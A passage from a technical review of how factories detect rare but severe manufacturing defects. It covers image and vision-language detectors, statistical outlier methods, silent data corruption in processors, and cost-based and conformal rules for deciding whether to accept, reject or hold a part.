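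On the third profile, the same treatment cut CFlow from 0.721 to 0.309 and PatchCore from 0.820 to 0.723. Some of the removed images were probably good parts with an unusual appearance, and a detector that never sees those will tend to reject similar ones. So agreement among detectors is a cheap way to find training images that deserve a second look, but somebody has to look at them before deleting anything. (Szklarzewski and colleagues went on to build a review tool for the laboratory's inspectors.)

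### Damaged goods in Amazon's warehouses

Detectors score lowest on a dataset from outside manufacturing. *Kaputt* (2025) presents 238,421 images of 48,376 different items in trays, taken in Amazon's logistics operations. People labelled 100,267 of the images, including 29,316 that show damage such as crushed boxes, tears and spills. Items lie at any angle, their packaging changes, and a detector gets at most three reference pictures of each item.

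The methods that were not trained on the labelled images all scored 56.96% AUROC or lower. PatchCore scored 54.7%. In a sample of 50 of its false alarms, 42 occurred because the item differed harmlessly from the reference images, for example by lying the other way up.

This result is a poor estimate of how PatchCore would perform on a production line, where a fixture can hold every part in the same position and thousands of defect-free examples are available. But it shows how heavily one-class methods depend on those conditions. A factory that makes small batches of many products, or tips loose parts onto a belt, has some of the same difficulties as the warehouse.

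A small image classifier trained on the labelled damage did better, scoring 94.3%. But the supervised score fell to 74.4% when only 1% of the training images showed damage, and that is still 500 times the share of severe defects on the hypothetical production line. Even with the full training set, a threshold that flagged 1% of undamaged items would have caught only 59% of damaged ones. Giving another trained model the reference pictures as well lowered its AUROC from 92.5% to 84.3%, probably because it averaged the features of all the pictures.

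The retail track of the 2026 challenge used an extended dataset, Kaputt 2. In *Defect Detection Gets Real*, Guerrero (2026) names Xian Tao as the winner for best performance and writes that the winning entries show the gap between benchmarks and the real world can be closed. Guerrero works for one of the sponsors and gives no scores, so it is hard to know how much of the gap the entries closed.

### Vision-language models as inspectors

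A vision-language model can inspect a part it wasn't trained on, using a picture and written instructions. *Kaputt* uses typical instructions, which tell the model that it is an expert in quality control, list the kinds of damage to look for and explain some exceptions, such as a dirty tray, which doesn't count as damage. The model has to reason step by step, then answer "damaged" or "undamaged" and give a severity from 0 to 10. A second version adds five pictures of damaged items with example answers.

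This approach is attractive for rare defects because an engineer can describe a fault that nobody has photographed, but the early results were poor. *Kaputt* reports that MMAD, a benchmark of industrial defects from the same period, found such models good at describing objects but unreliable at finding anomalies. In the warehouse tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of any untrained method, at 56.96%. Pixtral, an open model, scored about 51%, and training it on 10,000 labelled images made almost no difference. The models noticed gross damage but overlooked small defects. The researchers examined 50 items that Claude missed, and 42 had subtle damage.

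Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of what a vision-language model could do on a production line now.

Models that link pictures with words also do better as components of a larger system. Heckler-Kram and colleagues describe a second track of the 2025 challenge, in which entrants had between one and eight good images of each product and had to find both structural and logical defects. The winning system, FastLogSAD, had an average F1 of 93.6%. Most of the test images were defective, so a random model would score 77.3%, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. An earlier method called WinCLIP, which compares pictures with written descriptions of good and damaged objects, scored 78.0%, barely better than chance. FastLogSAD's gain over chance is still substantial, and it needed very few pictures, with an F1 of 92.9%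 from a single good image per product.

The result may be inflated because the organisers picked the best threshold for each product after testing, and because the underlying models may have seen the test images during their original training, which the organisers could not rule out. They recommend testing such systems on a factory's private images.

For a more recent contest on semiconductor wafers, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave entrants 1,492 microscope images with seven kinds of defect, then tested their systems on 2,323 images with different lighting, surface textures and defect sizes (*ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading*). The winning team combined three vision-language models. It trained two on the contest images, used the third without further training, and gave all three the same written description of what each defect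 looks like. It also generated about 390 artificial images of the two rarest kinds, dents and damage, and gave rare kinds more weight in training.

The table shows the top three teams' results. "Screening" combines the share of defective images caught with the share of good ones passed.

| Team | Approach | Marking defects | Naming defects | Screening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-Seekers | Three vision-language models | 0.618 | 0.746 | 0.992 | 0.806 |
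| KZRR_sdu | One-class detector, then a supervised one | 0.628 | 0.665 | 1.000 | 0.788 |
| trios | One-class detector feeding a supervised one | 0.467 | 0.590 | 1.000 | 0.717 |

The vision-language models won mainly because they were better at naming defects. On the most important decision in inspection, whether a part is defective at all, two teams got perfect scores by combining a detector trained on good images with one trained on known defects. This supports the pairing suggested earlier for the imaginary line, although the test had only 489 good images and used the same seven kinds of defect as training. Most teams outside the top five scored below 0.56 on this decision with the same data, so success depended heavily on how each team built its system.

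### What the scores leave out

None of these benchmarks weights a missed defect by the harm it would do. AUROC and PG2 ignore severity, as explained in the first section. AU-PRO gives equal weight to every defective area, segmentation F1 to every pixel, and macro F1 to every image of a given class.

A measure that did account for harm would be easy to write down:

severity-weighted miss rate = cost of the defects missed ÷ cost of all defects

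On the hypothetical line, the installed model misses 3.9% of defects but has a severity-weighted miss rate of 99.5%. The alternative model misses 9.8% of defects, but its severity-weighted miss rate is only 0.05%. The severity-weighted rate is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of what each defect would cost if it escaped, and a test set with enough severe defects to give a meaningful result.

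Three people graded each item in the *Kaputt* dataset, which labels damage as minor if the item might still be acceptable and major if the damage compromises the item or risks doing so. *Kaputt* reports a separate average precision score for major damage, but average precision depends on how common the damage is, and major damage is rarer. A lower score for major damage therefore doesn't prove that it is harder for a method to detect. Recall for each grade at the same threshold would have been more useful.

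The second track of the contest run by Sun and colleagues was about severity itself. Entrants had to grade 1,388 wafer defects as "Acceptable", "Marginal NG", "NG" or "Gross NG", where NG stands for "not good". Grading made up 60% of the final score, and the organisers measured it by quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (sum of squared grading errors ÷ sum expected by chance)

The error for each defect is the number of steps between the true grade and the predicted one, squared. Calling a gross defect acceptable is three steps out and counts as 9, while calling it NG is one step out and counts as 1. Kappa compares the total error with the total expected if the predicted grades were shuffled among the defects. A kappa of 1 means every grade is right, and 0 means the predictions are no better than shuffled grades.

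The seven teams scored between 0.790 and 0.907. The winners added a severity output to a standard network that outlines objects, and trained it in about half an hour. MAOL, the grading method from the previous section, scored 0.891. Another team scored 0.885 by measuring each defect's size, shape and appearance and giving those measurements to a much simpler classifier. Grading visible defects on a wafer therefore seems feasible once somebody has labelled enough of them.

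But a model with a high kappa can still make the worst mistakes. Suppose a test set has 400 acceptable defects, 400 marginal, 200 NG and 20 gross. A model that calls all 20 gross defects acceptable but grades the other 1,000 perfectly has a kappa of 0.85, within the range of the contest entries. Kappa stays high because there are only 20 errors, even though each counts as 9.

Calling an acceptable blemish gross also lowers kappa as much as calling a gross defect acceptable, although the first mistake wastes a part and the second may put a dangerous one in a customer's hands. Every image in the severity test contained a defect, so the track did not show how many good parts a system would reject to achieve its grades. The contest is a useful first step because it gets researchers to compete on grading severity. The next step that would help factories is publishing the table of true against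 predicted grades, which would show how many gross defects each system called acceptable.

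## Finding outliers in process and test measurements

Many severe defects are invisible to a camera. A loose screw may look just like a tight one, and a weak solder joint may sit inside a sealed housing. But such defects often change a measurement the factory already records, such as voltage, torque or temperature. Most methods for finding them flag readings that are unusual for the process.

### Control charts

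The American physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s. Engineers plot a measurement over time and draw two limits around its average:

control limits = average ± 3 × standard deviation

Suppose a machine tightens screws to an average of 10 newton metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The control limits mark the range the process normally stays within, which here is 9.7 to 10.3. A screw tightened to 10.4 should be investigated, even if the design specification allows anything from 9 to 11 because the product can tolerate it.

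If the readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance. On the imaginary line, a single measurement would put about 2,700 good parts in a million outside the limits. With 100 independent measurements, 24% of good parts would have at least one reading outside its limits. A factory that takes many measurements of each part therefore has to widen its limits, which lets more defects through.

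Many control charts plot the average of a small sample, which is better for detecting a worn tool than for finding one bad part. In a sample of five, a part that is five standard deviations too high raises the average by only one standard deviation. Averages of five readings vary less than single readings, so this rise equals 2.2 standard deviations of the average, which is still below the usual alarm limit of three.

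### Odd combinations and Hotelling's T-squared

Separate limits for each measurement also miss parts whose readings are normal individually but unusual in combination. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* recommends studying all of a product's properties together.

Suppose a factory tests motors, and their speed and current have a correlation of 0.9, so a motor that is high on one is usually high on the other. One motor's speed is two standard deviations above average, and its current is two standard deviations below. It passes both three-sigma limits, but that combination of speed and current is very unusual.

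Hotelling's T-squared, which PRIMER-e's *Classical multivariate control chart* describes as a normalised deviation from the target averages, takes the correlation into account. It is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which one version of PatchCore uses for image patches. For two measurements with correlation ρ, expressed as z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from average, the formula is:

T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

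For the strange motor:

T² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 = 80

The T² limit is about 11.8, which good parts exceed 0.27% of the time, so the motor fails by a wide margin. A motor at +2 on both measurements has a T² of only 4.2 and passes. The results differ because speed and current normally stay close together. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a difference of 4 is nearly nine standard deviations from normal.

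T-squared can also catch combinations of independent measurements. In the first section, 20 parts in a million had two features that were harmless alone, each found in 0.45% of parts. If each feature is a reading between 2.52 and 3 standard deviations above average, a range that contains about 0.45% of a bell curve, all 20 parts are within the separate limits. But each part has a T² of at least 12.7, which exceeds the combined limit.

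The method works less well with many measurements. With 100, an engineer has to estimate 4,950 correlations, and the T² limit rises to about 144. If the measurements are independent, a part with one reading five standard deviations off has an average T² of about 124 and usually passes, although that reading would fail its own three-sigma limit. So it makes sense to keep the separate limits as well. A high T² also doesn't show which measurement is responsible.

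### Outliers that hide themselves

Engineers calculate limits from data that may already contain defects. Suppose the torque readings for ten screws are 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2 and 20. The last is obviously wrong, but it raises the average to 11 and the standard deviation to 3.16. The three-sigma limits are then 1.5 and 20.5, so the bad screw passes. Statisticians call this masking. Three-sigma limits calculated from a batch of ten can't flag any reading in that batch, however extreme, because no reading can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the batch average.

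Robust estimates remedy this because a few extreme values barely affect them. The median replaces the average, and the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48, replaces the standard deviation. For the ten screws, these are 10.0 and 0.15, which gives limits of about 9.6 and 10.4.

Masking can happen in large batches too. If the 1,000 minor defects on the imaginary line all had readings 30 standard deviations too high, they would raise the estimated standard deviation by 38%. A severe defect four standard deviations from average would then pass. T-squared needs the same protection, commonly by estimating the averages and correlations from the half of the parts that cluster most tightly. No robust method helps if most of the batch is bad, because the median is then bad too.

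### Part average testing

Makers of automotive chips apply robust limits to each batch. AEC-Q001, a guideline from the Automotive Electronics Council, describes part average testing, which rejects chips that meet the specification but differ too much from the others, because whatever made them unusual may also make them fail later. DigiKey's *Automotive Grade Transistors and Discretes* (2012), a presentation for engineers, calls part average testing the most significant improvement in the automotive-grade process over the standard one.

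The guideline's limits are:

limits = median ± 6 × (range of the middle half of readings ÷ 1.35)

Suppose the specification allows a chip to leak up to 100 nanoamps. In one lot, the median leakage is 10 nanoamps, and the middle half of the chips leak between 9.3 and 10.7. The outlier limits for that lot are about 3.8 and 16.2, so a chip that leaks 40 nanoamps fails even though it is well within the specification.

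Manufacturers run the test on the wafer before cutting it into chips, and again after assembly. DigiKey lists three types of wafer test. The dynamic type recalculates the limits for each batch. The geographic type rejects a chip that passes but has failing neighbours. Wafer map stacking looks for positions that fail on one wafer after another.

Part average testing checks each measurement separately, so it would pass the strange motor. Its limits are wide to avoid rejecting good chips, but they also pass a defect five standard deviations from the median. If readings followed a bell curve, only about two good chips in a billion would fail on any one measurement, though real readings often have longer tails.

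Few public figures show how many escapes the method prevents or how many good chips it rejects. The blog Computer Architecture Today puts manufacturers' targets at 100 defective parts per million for commercial chips and close to zero for automotive ones, but these targets don't show whether the method works. The case for the method depends more on how much an escape costs. On the imaginary line, rejecting 1,000 good parts to stop one severe defect would be worthwhile if each part cost less than 500 dollars.

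### Distance, density and isolation

T-squared assumes that good parts form a single cluster. If a line makes two variants of a product, a defective part halfway between them may be close to the overall average and get a low score. Three common methods avoid this assumption.

The nearest-neighbour method scores each whole part by its distance to its nearest neighbour, much as PatchCore scores image patches. Among the ten torque readings, the bad screw's reading is 9.8 from its nearest neighbour, and every other reading is within 0.1 of its own.

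Local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a part with how crowded it is around the part's neighbours. Suppose parts of one variant are typically 0.1 apart and parts of another are typically 2 apart. A part that is 1 away from the first group is about ten times as isolated as its neighbours, so its local outlier factor is about 10, compared with about 1 for a normal part. Distance alone would not single it out, because parts of the second variant are even farther apart.

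An isolation forest picks a measurement at random, splits the parts at a random point in its range, and repeats this until each part is alone. Outliers need fewer splits to isolate. For example, if nine screws measure between 9.8 and 10.2 and a tenth measures 20, the first split has a 96% chance of falling between 10.2 and 20, which isolates the bad screw.

Nearest-neighbour distance and local outlier factor did best with very few faulty parts in the simulation by Wheat and colleagues, but they can miss defects if the training data contain a cluster of similar ones. If a chipped tool produces 30 identical faults, each has 29 close neighbours and looks normal, which is another form of masking.

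### Predicting failures at Bosch

In 2016 the engineering company Bosch released production data for a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The data, mentioned earlier, cover 1,183,747 parts, about 0.6% of which failed. They have 4,264 features, according to *Evaluating the Role of Data Enrichment Approaches Towards Rare Event Analysis* (2024). Many values are missing because different parts go through different stations. Mangal and Kumar (2017), in *Using Big Data to Enhance the Bosch Production Line Performance*, counted more than 7,000 routes through 51 stations.

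Their best model combined many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its AUROC was 71.8%. The 20% of parts it ranked as most likely to fail included about half the failures. Bosch would have to check about 237,000 parts to find them, or 67 for every failure, compared with 167 if it checked at random.

Mangal and Kumar also tried a much stricter threshold, which flagged only 3,235 parts and gave a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.227 (a perfect classifier scores 1). These figures imply that about 1,100 of the flagged parts, or a third, were real failures. That is impressive when only one part in 167 fails, and it would be useful for deciding which parts get an expensive extra test. But the model missed the other 6,000 failures, or about 85%, so it could not replace the existing tests.

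Flagging every part that went through station 32, which Mangal and Kumar suspect handles reprocessing, would have caught about as many failures. Of those 24,543 parts, 4.7% failed, so this crude rule would have caught about 1,150 failures but also rejected over 23,000 good parts.

The model scored 0.215 on the contest's own test data. Adding more time-based features raised this to 0.407, which ranked the team around 252nd of 1,283 in early November 2016. If a model with that score flagged as many parts as actually failed, it would catch about 41% of the failures, and about 41% of its flags would be right.

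The gain from timing may mean that failures at Bosch come in runs, for example when a machine goes out of adjustment. If so, timing would help with defects that share a cause, but not with a severe defect that occurs alone.

### Processors that silently compute wrong answers

Some defective processors pass all their factory tests and then make occasional mistakes in use. When a program finishes normally but its output is wrong, the error is called silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) described such errors at Google. Meta (2025) warns that they can go unnoticed for a long time because the hardware leaves no trace of them.

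These defects are rare but far more common than chipmakers intend. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres are defective but passed factory testing, against an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, 50 times the rate of severe defects on the imaginary line. This rate is a lower bound because Google can count only the chips it has caught. It varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and the newer generations were not clearly better.

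Some defective chips pass partly because factories rarely test a chip for more than several minutes. On two of the platforms, the median defective processor produced one wrong output per 1,220 hours of checking. If the errors came at random, a ten-minute test of the same kind would catch such a processor about once in 7,300 attempts. Factory tests do better because they also use patterns designed to expose faults, but many of those patterns assume simple faults, such as a signal stuck at 0 or 1, that don't match real defects well.

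A chip may fail only at certain combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Other chips work properly in the factory and deteriorate soon afterwards. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the makers for analysis, choosing the most interesting ones. Of these, 29% failed tests they had previously passed, and the makers couldn't reproduce any fault in another 36%.

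A defective chip can give different results for the same calculation. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary programs to carry out instructions twice and compare the results. This can reveal a fault because the state of the rest of the chip changes between the two attempts, which can change the error. They tested over 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective, and detected 100 of them. Their checks caught 39% more servers than the checks of final output already in the same programs. Only one of the defective servers they analysed made errors when tested with a single instruction, while the others made errors only on longer sequences, up to whole programs. The method can't detect a chip that gives the same wrong answer every time.

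Most defective machines come to light after they have started work. Mitra and colleagues give figures for one widely used type of server at Google:

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the server started work | 12% | 479 |
| Tests during idle time or maintenance | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
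| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

The third row includes a simple outlier rule for crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. For example, Google may suspect a processor core if, within 30 days, it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's kernel crashes, with at least five crashes in three or more different functions. Crashes in many functions on one core suggest a hardware defect, because a software bug would normally crash the same function on many cores. More than 70% of the cores the rule flagged were found to corrupt data silently, fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained uncertain.

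Meta uses two kinds of test and recommends using both (Meta, 2022). *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) reports that one takes machines out of service for several minutes, covers the fleet about every 60 days and detects about 93% of defects. The other runs for milliseconds alongside normal work, covers the fleet about once a week and detects about 77%. These are presumably percentages of the defects Meta eventually found, since nobody can count the ones it never found.

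Chatzopoulos and colleagues also simulated about 225,000 faulty processors to see which faults most often corrupt results silently. Faults in the circuits that add whole numbers did so least often. Programs use those circuits to calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address usually crashes the program, which draws attention to the chip. Faults in the circuits that process many numbers at once silently corrupted results far more often.

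Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies use to train AI models, have the same problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In ByteDance's experience, standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, because a GPU may make mistakes only with particular data. When a training job goes wrong, ByteDance's engineers now rerun it with the same data on two groups of machines and look for the first point where the results differ. They have handled 40 incidents this way, and diagnosis time has fallen from days to under an hour.

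Only 25% of the faults at ByteDance appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, while 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the GPUs wore out and were not defective when made. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that get worse in early use, and don't expect ordinary ageing to be the cause. The two groups studied mostly different chips, and 23 GPUs is a small sample. A chip may also make errors long before anyone notices. If wear causes even some of the faults, a perfect factory test would not catch those faults.

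More testing in the data centre can give false confidence. Mitra and colleagues describe many occasions when their tests found fewer and fewer defective chips and so seemed thorough, until further tests found many others. Google screens its whole fleet again when a substantially better test becomes available.

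## Turning a score into a decision to accept, reject or hold

Google can keep testing its chips for years after installing them, but most factories have to decide about a part once, before it ships. A score alone doesn't settle that decision, because the right threshold also depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a part has probability p of being defective. Accepting it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of an escape. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_reject, where C_reject is the cost of wasting a good part. Rejecting is cheaper when:

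p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_reject

which rearranges to:

p > C_reject ÷ (C_reject + C_miss)

This is a special case of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, a rule that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out for any number of options. The special case assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

If a false reject costs the imaginary factory $10, the factory should reject a part when the chance of a minor defect exceeds 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.167. For a severe defect, the threshold is 10 ÷ 500,010, or about 0.00002.

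That is also how often severe defects occur on the line, so a model that gives every part the average risk provides no reason to accept any of them. Accepting the whole output would cost $10,050,000 in escapes. Rejecting it would waste 998,980 good parts at a cost of $9,989,800, which is about $60,000 less. Accepting a part is justified only if the model provides evidence that the part is safer than average.

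### Why one score for all defects fails

With several kinds of defect, the expected cost of accepting a part is the sum of each defect's probability times its own cost, as lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, explain. On the imaginary line, the factory should reject a part if:

50 × p(minor) + 500,000 × p(severe) > 10 × p(good)

Consider two parts:

| Part | Chance of a minor defect | Chance of a severe defect | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Decision |
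|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | $5 | $9 | Accept |
| B | 0% | 0.1% | $500 | $9.99 | Reject |

A model that gives only the overall chance of a defect scores part A at 10% and part B at 0.1%, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Any threshold low enough to reject B also rejects A and a huge number of good parts, since 0.1% is the average chance of a minor defect.

Anomaly scores have the same problem, and they also aren't probabilities. The factory needs a separate estimate for severe defects, or at least a separate detector with its own threshold.

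### Calibration at 20 parts per million

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are right. A model is calibrated if, among the parts to which it gives a 1% chance of a defect, about 1% are defective. According to *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021), a well-calibrated model with a cost-based threshold can generally achieve the same result as training with the costs built in.

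Calibration for minor defects can be rough, because a model that estimates 12% instead of 10% still leads to the right decision. For severe defects, an error of 0.01 percentage points is five times the threshold. When Sapoutzoglou and colleagues tested classifiers that sorted shaver defects into three types, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 to 27 percentage points. The test was small and involved classifying defects, not detecting them, but even a gap of nine points is more than 4,000 times the threshold for severe defects.

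A factory would also struggle to check whether its model was calibrated. Suppose the model gives each of 100,000 parts a severe-defect risk of 0.00001, low enough to accept, and each of another 100,000 a risk of 0.00004, high enough to reject. If both estimates are right, the safer group will contain one severe defect on average and the riskier group four. There is a 26% chance of finding two or more in the safer group and a 9% chance of finding at most one in the riskier group. These chances apply only if somebody recognises every severe defect among the 200,000 parts.

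Class weights distort a model's probabilities by design. *SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) trained its risk scores with balanced classes and for this reason used them only to rank images. In principle, an engineer can undo the distortion. If the weights make severe defects count as much as everything else combined, the model's odds of a severe defect are about 50,000 times too high. An output of 0.9, or odds of nine to one, then means a real probability of about 0.00018, or one in 5,600. An output of 0.5 means 0.00002, which happens to be the cost threshold. The conversion doesn't correct the model's other errors, though, and a model that has memorised its 20 severe examples may give the next one an output close to zero.

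### Failure mode and effects analysis

Many factories don't have a dollar figure for each kind of escape, but they have severity ratings. These come from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a product or process could fail and decide which to work on first. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates the method to 1949 and notes that the car industry requires it.

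Engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often its cause arises) and for detection (10 means that the existing checks will probably miss it). Traditionally, they then multiplied the ratings:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Multiplying the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection gives a score of 50 for a failure rated 10, 1 and 5, and 100 for one rated 4, 5 and 5. A rare failure that could kill somebody therefore ranks below a fairly common nuisance.

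The ratings also understate differences in harm. A severe escape on the imaginary line costs 10,000 times as much as a minor one, but severity ratings can differ by a factor of ten at most. As a partial safeguard, older manuals required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number, according to an article in Quality Digest (2020).

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with "action priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). Engineers look up the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection and read off a priority of high, medium or low. The tables give the most weight to severity and the least to detection. A high priority requires an improvement or a written justification for not making one, while a low priority requires neither.

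The tables don't always put the severe failure first. In the matrix Barsalou gives, both failures in the example above are rated low, because an occurrence rating of 1 now means that the failure physically can't happen. It used to mean no more than one failure in 1.5 million opportunities.

A defect that occurs at 20 ppm doesn't qualify for an occurrence rating of 1 under either definition. If engineers rate it 2, the old formula gives it a score of 100, the same as the nuisance. The new tables make it a medium priority, or a high one if its detection rating is 7 or worse, and leave the nuisance at low. This is an improvement, but the priority now depends heavily on whether engineers judge a defect to be rare or impossible. If they wrongly give a deadly defect an occurrence rating of 1, it gets a low priority even if no check could find it.

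Barsalou compared the two systems on 10,000 random combinations of ratings. Of the 3,199 combinations rated high priority under the tables, 249 had a risk priority number below 100, the cutoff used in the study. A factory using that cutoff would not have acted on them. Real ratings aren't random, so the share in a factory could be quite different.

Neither system handles combinations of events well. Barsalou mentions that FMEA tends to overlook failures caused by several events together. The Bolt's battery cells failed in this way, through a torn tab combined with a folded separator.

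### A cap on misses for each kind of defect

A factory that can't estimate the cost of a missed defect can instead limit the share of defects it misses. This approach, called Neyman-Pearson classification, caps the rate of the more serious error and then minimizes the other. For example, the factory might decide to pass at most 1% of severe defects and, within that limit, reject as few good parts as it can.

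Choosing a threshold that would have kept the error rate within the limit on past data does not reliably keep it there on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set thresholds this way with a limit of 5%. The true error rate exceeded the limit in about half of them. Cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn, did no better.

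Tong and colleagues' solution is to keep some examples of the class that matters most out of training and rank their scores. They then choose a threshold with a safety margin. The widest margin puts it just below the lowest score of the n defects kept back, and then:

chance that the true miss rate exceeds the cap ≤ (1 − cap)^n

For a 1% cap and a 5% chance of exceeding it, n must be at least 299. The imaginary line would have to make about 15 million parts to produce that many severe defects. With only 20 severe defects, the lowest cap the factory could set at the same confidence is about 14%.

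The cap has to apply to each kind of defect separately, because a limit on the overall miss rate, like the 2% in PG2, can be met even if every severe defect gets through. Separate caps work best with separate scores, because with a single score the strictest cap determines the threshold for every kind of defect.

A cap also doesn't account for the cost of meeting it. If severe defects look much like good parts, a 1% limit might mean rejecting half the output. The cost rule would at least show whether that was worth the money.

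### Weighing the worst outcomes

A third approach is to use the worst results instead of the overall average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 0.01%.

Suppose the factory can either miss one severe defect in a million parts or reject 50,000 more good ones. Both options cost $500,000, so they are equal under the cost rule. But among the 100 parts with the largest losses (the worst 0.01%), the average loss is $5,000 if the factory misses the defect and $10 if it rejects the good parts. A company that might not survive a recall would have good reason to reject the extra parts.

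*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trains models to keep CVaR within a limit and tests this on trading with grid-scale batteries. In a separate experiment, also outside manufacturing, it set a limit on missed tumour tissue in medical images and cut the false positive rate by an average of 23–42%, depending on the limit.

The main difficulty is estimating a factory's worst losses from data that rarely contain them. In a sample without severe defects, the worst loss might be a $50 blemish. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can make a factory more cautious about a risk it has already measured, but it can't reveal one that is missing from the data.

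### When to hold a part

So far the factory has had only two options. Suppose it can also hold a part for a further test that costs $2 and always gives the right answer. For severe defects, the expected costs are:

- accept: 500,000 × p
- reject: 10 × (1 − p)
- hold: 2

Accepting a part is cheapest when p is below 0.000004, rejecting it is cheapest when p is above 0.8, and holding it is cheapest in between. The factory should therefore hold nearly every part it would otherwise have rejected. Even with an uninformative model, testing all the parts would cost $2 million instead of about $10 million.

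The range shrinks quickly if the further test is fallible. If it misses 10% of severe defects, holding a part costs 2 + 50,000 × p, and rejecting becomes cheaper once p exceeds 0.00016. A part with a 1% chance of a severe defect should then go straight to scrap, because a one-in-ten chance of missing the defect is too expensive. (How reliably people check held parts is a subject of its own.)

The order of the checks also matters. The Philips shaver system sends a part to a person if the classifier is uncertain, but it accepts any part with a low anomaly score before measuring uncertainty. A severe defect with a low anomaly score therefore passes without human review.

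Estimates of uncertainty can be misleading. When Sapoutzoglou and colleagues tested one of their classifiers on two types of defect, the part of its estimated uncertainty that should reflect a lack of knowledge was zero in every configuration. They attribute this to the small test set and the estimation method, not to the model having nothing left to learn.

### Conformal risk control step by step

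Conformal methods use held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps an error rate within a chosen limit, however good the model is. Several of them limit false alarms on good parts, which is the wrong error for this purpose because a system can stay within that limit while missing every severe defect. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) takes this approach, as does *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025), which sorts cases into normal, faulty and ambiguous.

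Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that can limit misses. Applied to inspection, it works like this:

1. Set aside n defective parts that played no role in training, and score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable average miss rate.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of the n parts would pass.
4. Use the highest threshold for which (misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no more than the chosen rate. If there isn't one, hold or reject every part.

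The added 1 counts the next defective part as a miss. The method works because the next defect's score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores, provided the defect comes from the same source as the others.

With n defects, the lowest average miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 ÷ (n + 1), even if the factory misses none of them. To guarantee 1%, the factory therefore needs at least 99 severe defects, and the imaginary line would have to make about five million parts to produce that many. With 20 defects, the lowest rate is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%.

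The defects used for calibration also have to be the kind the factory most needs to catch. Suppose the factory calibrates on all 1,020 defects and accepts an average miss rate of 3%. The rule then allows 29 misses, which could include all 20 severe defects.

Even with the right defects, the guarantee is only an average over both the next case and the random choice of calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A factory that sets its threshold just below the lowest of 99 scores has a 37% chance of a true miss rate above 1%, and a 5% chance of one above 3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues' own results varied in this way when they calibrated a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, using 1,000 images and a 10% limit, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points,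 so the rate must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which sets a miss rate for camera-based fire alarms, points out that this is the main difference from the Neyman-Pearson method. A factory has to rely on a single threshold, so for severe defects a limit that holds with 95% confidence seems worth the extra examples, if the factory can get them.

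### Defects unlike the calibration set

No guarantee of this kind covers defects that differ from those used to set the threshold, and Yang and Wang's experiment shows that it can fail badly on them. Their system sharpens microscope images of semiconductor surfaces for a defect detector, and either returns each image automatically or sends it for review. They set a limit of 15% on the share of automatically returned defect images in which the detector found less than a quarter of the defect's pixels.

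The system was trained and calibrated on three classes of defect, with three others held back. In the three training runs that produced a usable threshold, the failure rate on new images was between 2% and 11% for familiar defects and between 81% and 90% for unfamiliar ones. Depending on the run, the system handled between a third and just over half of the images of unfamiliar defects automatically, without sending them to a person.

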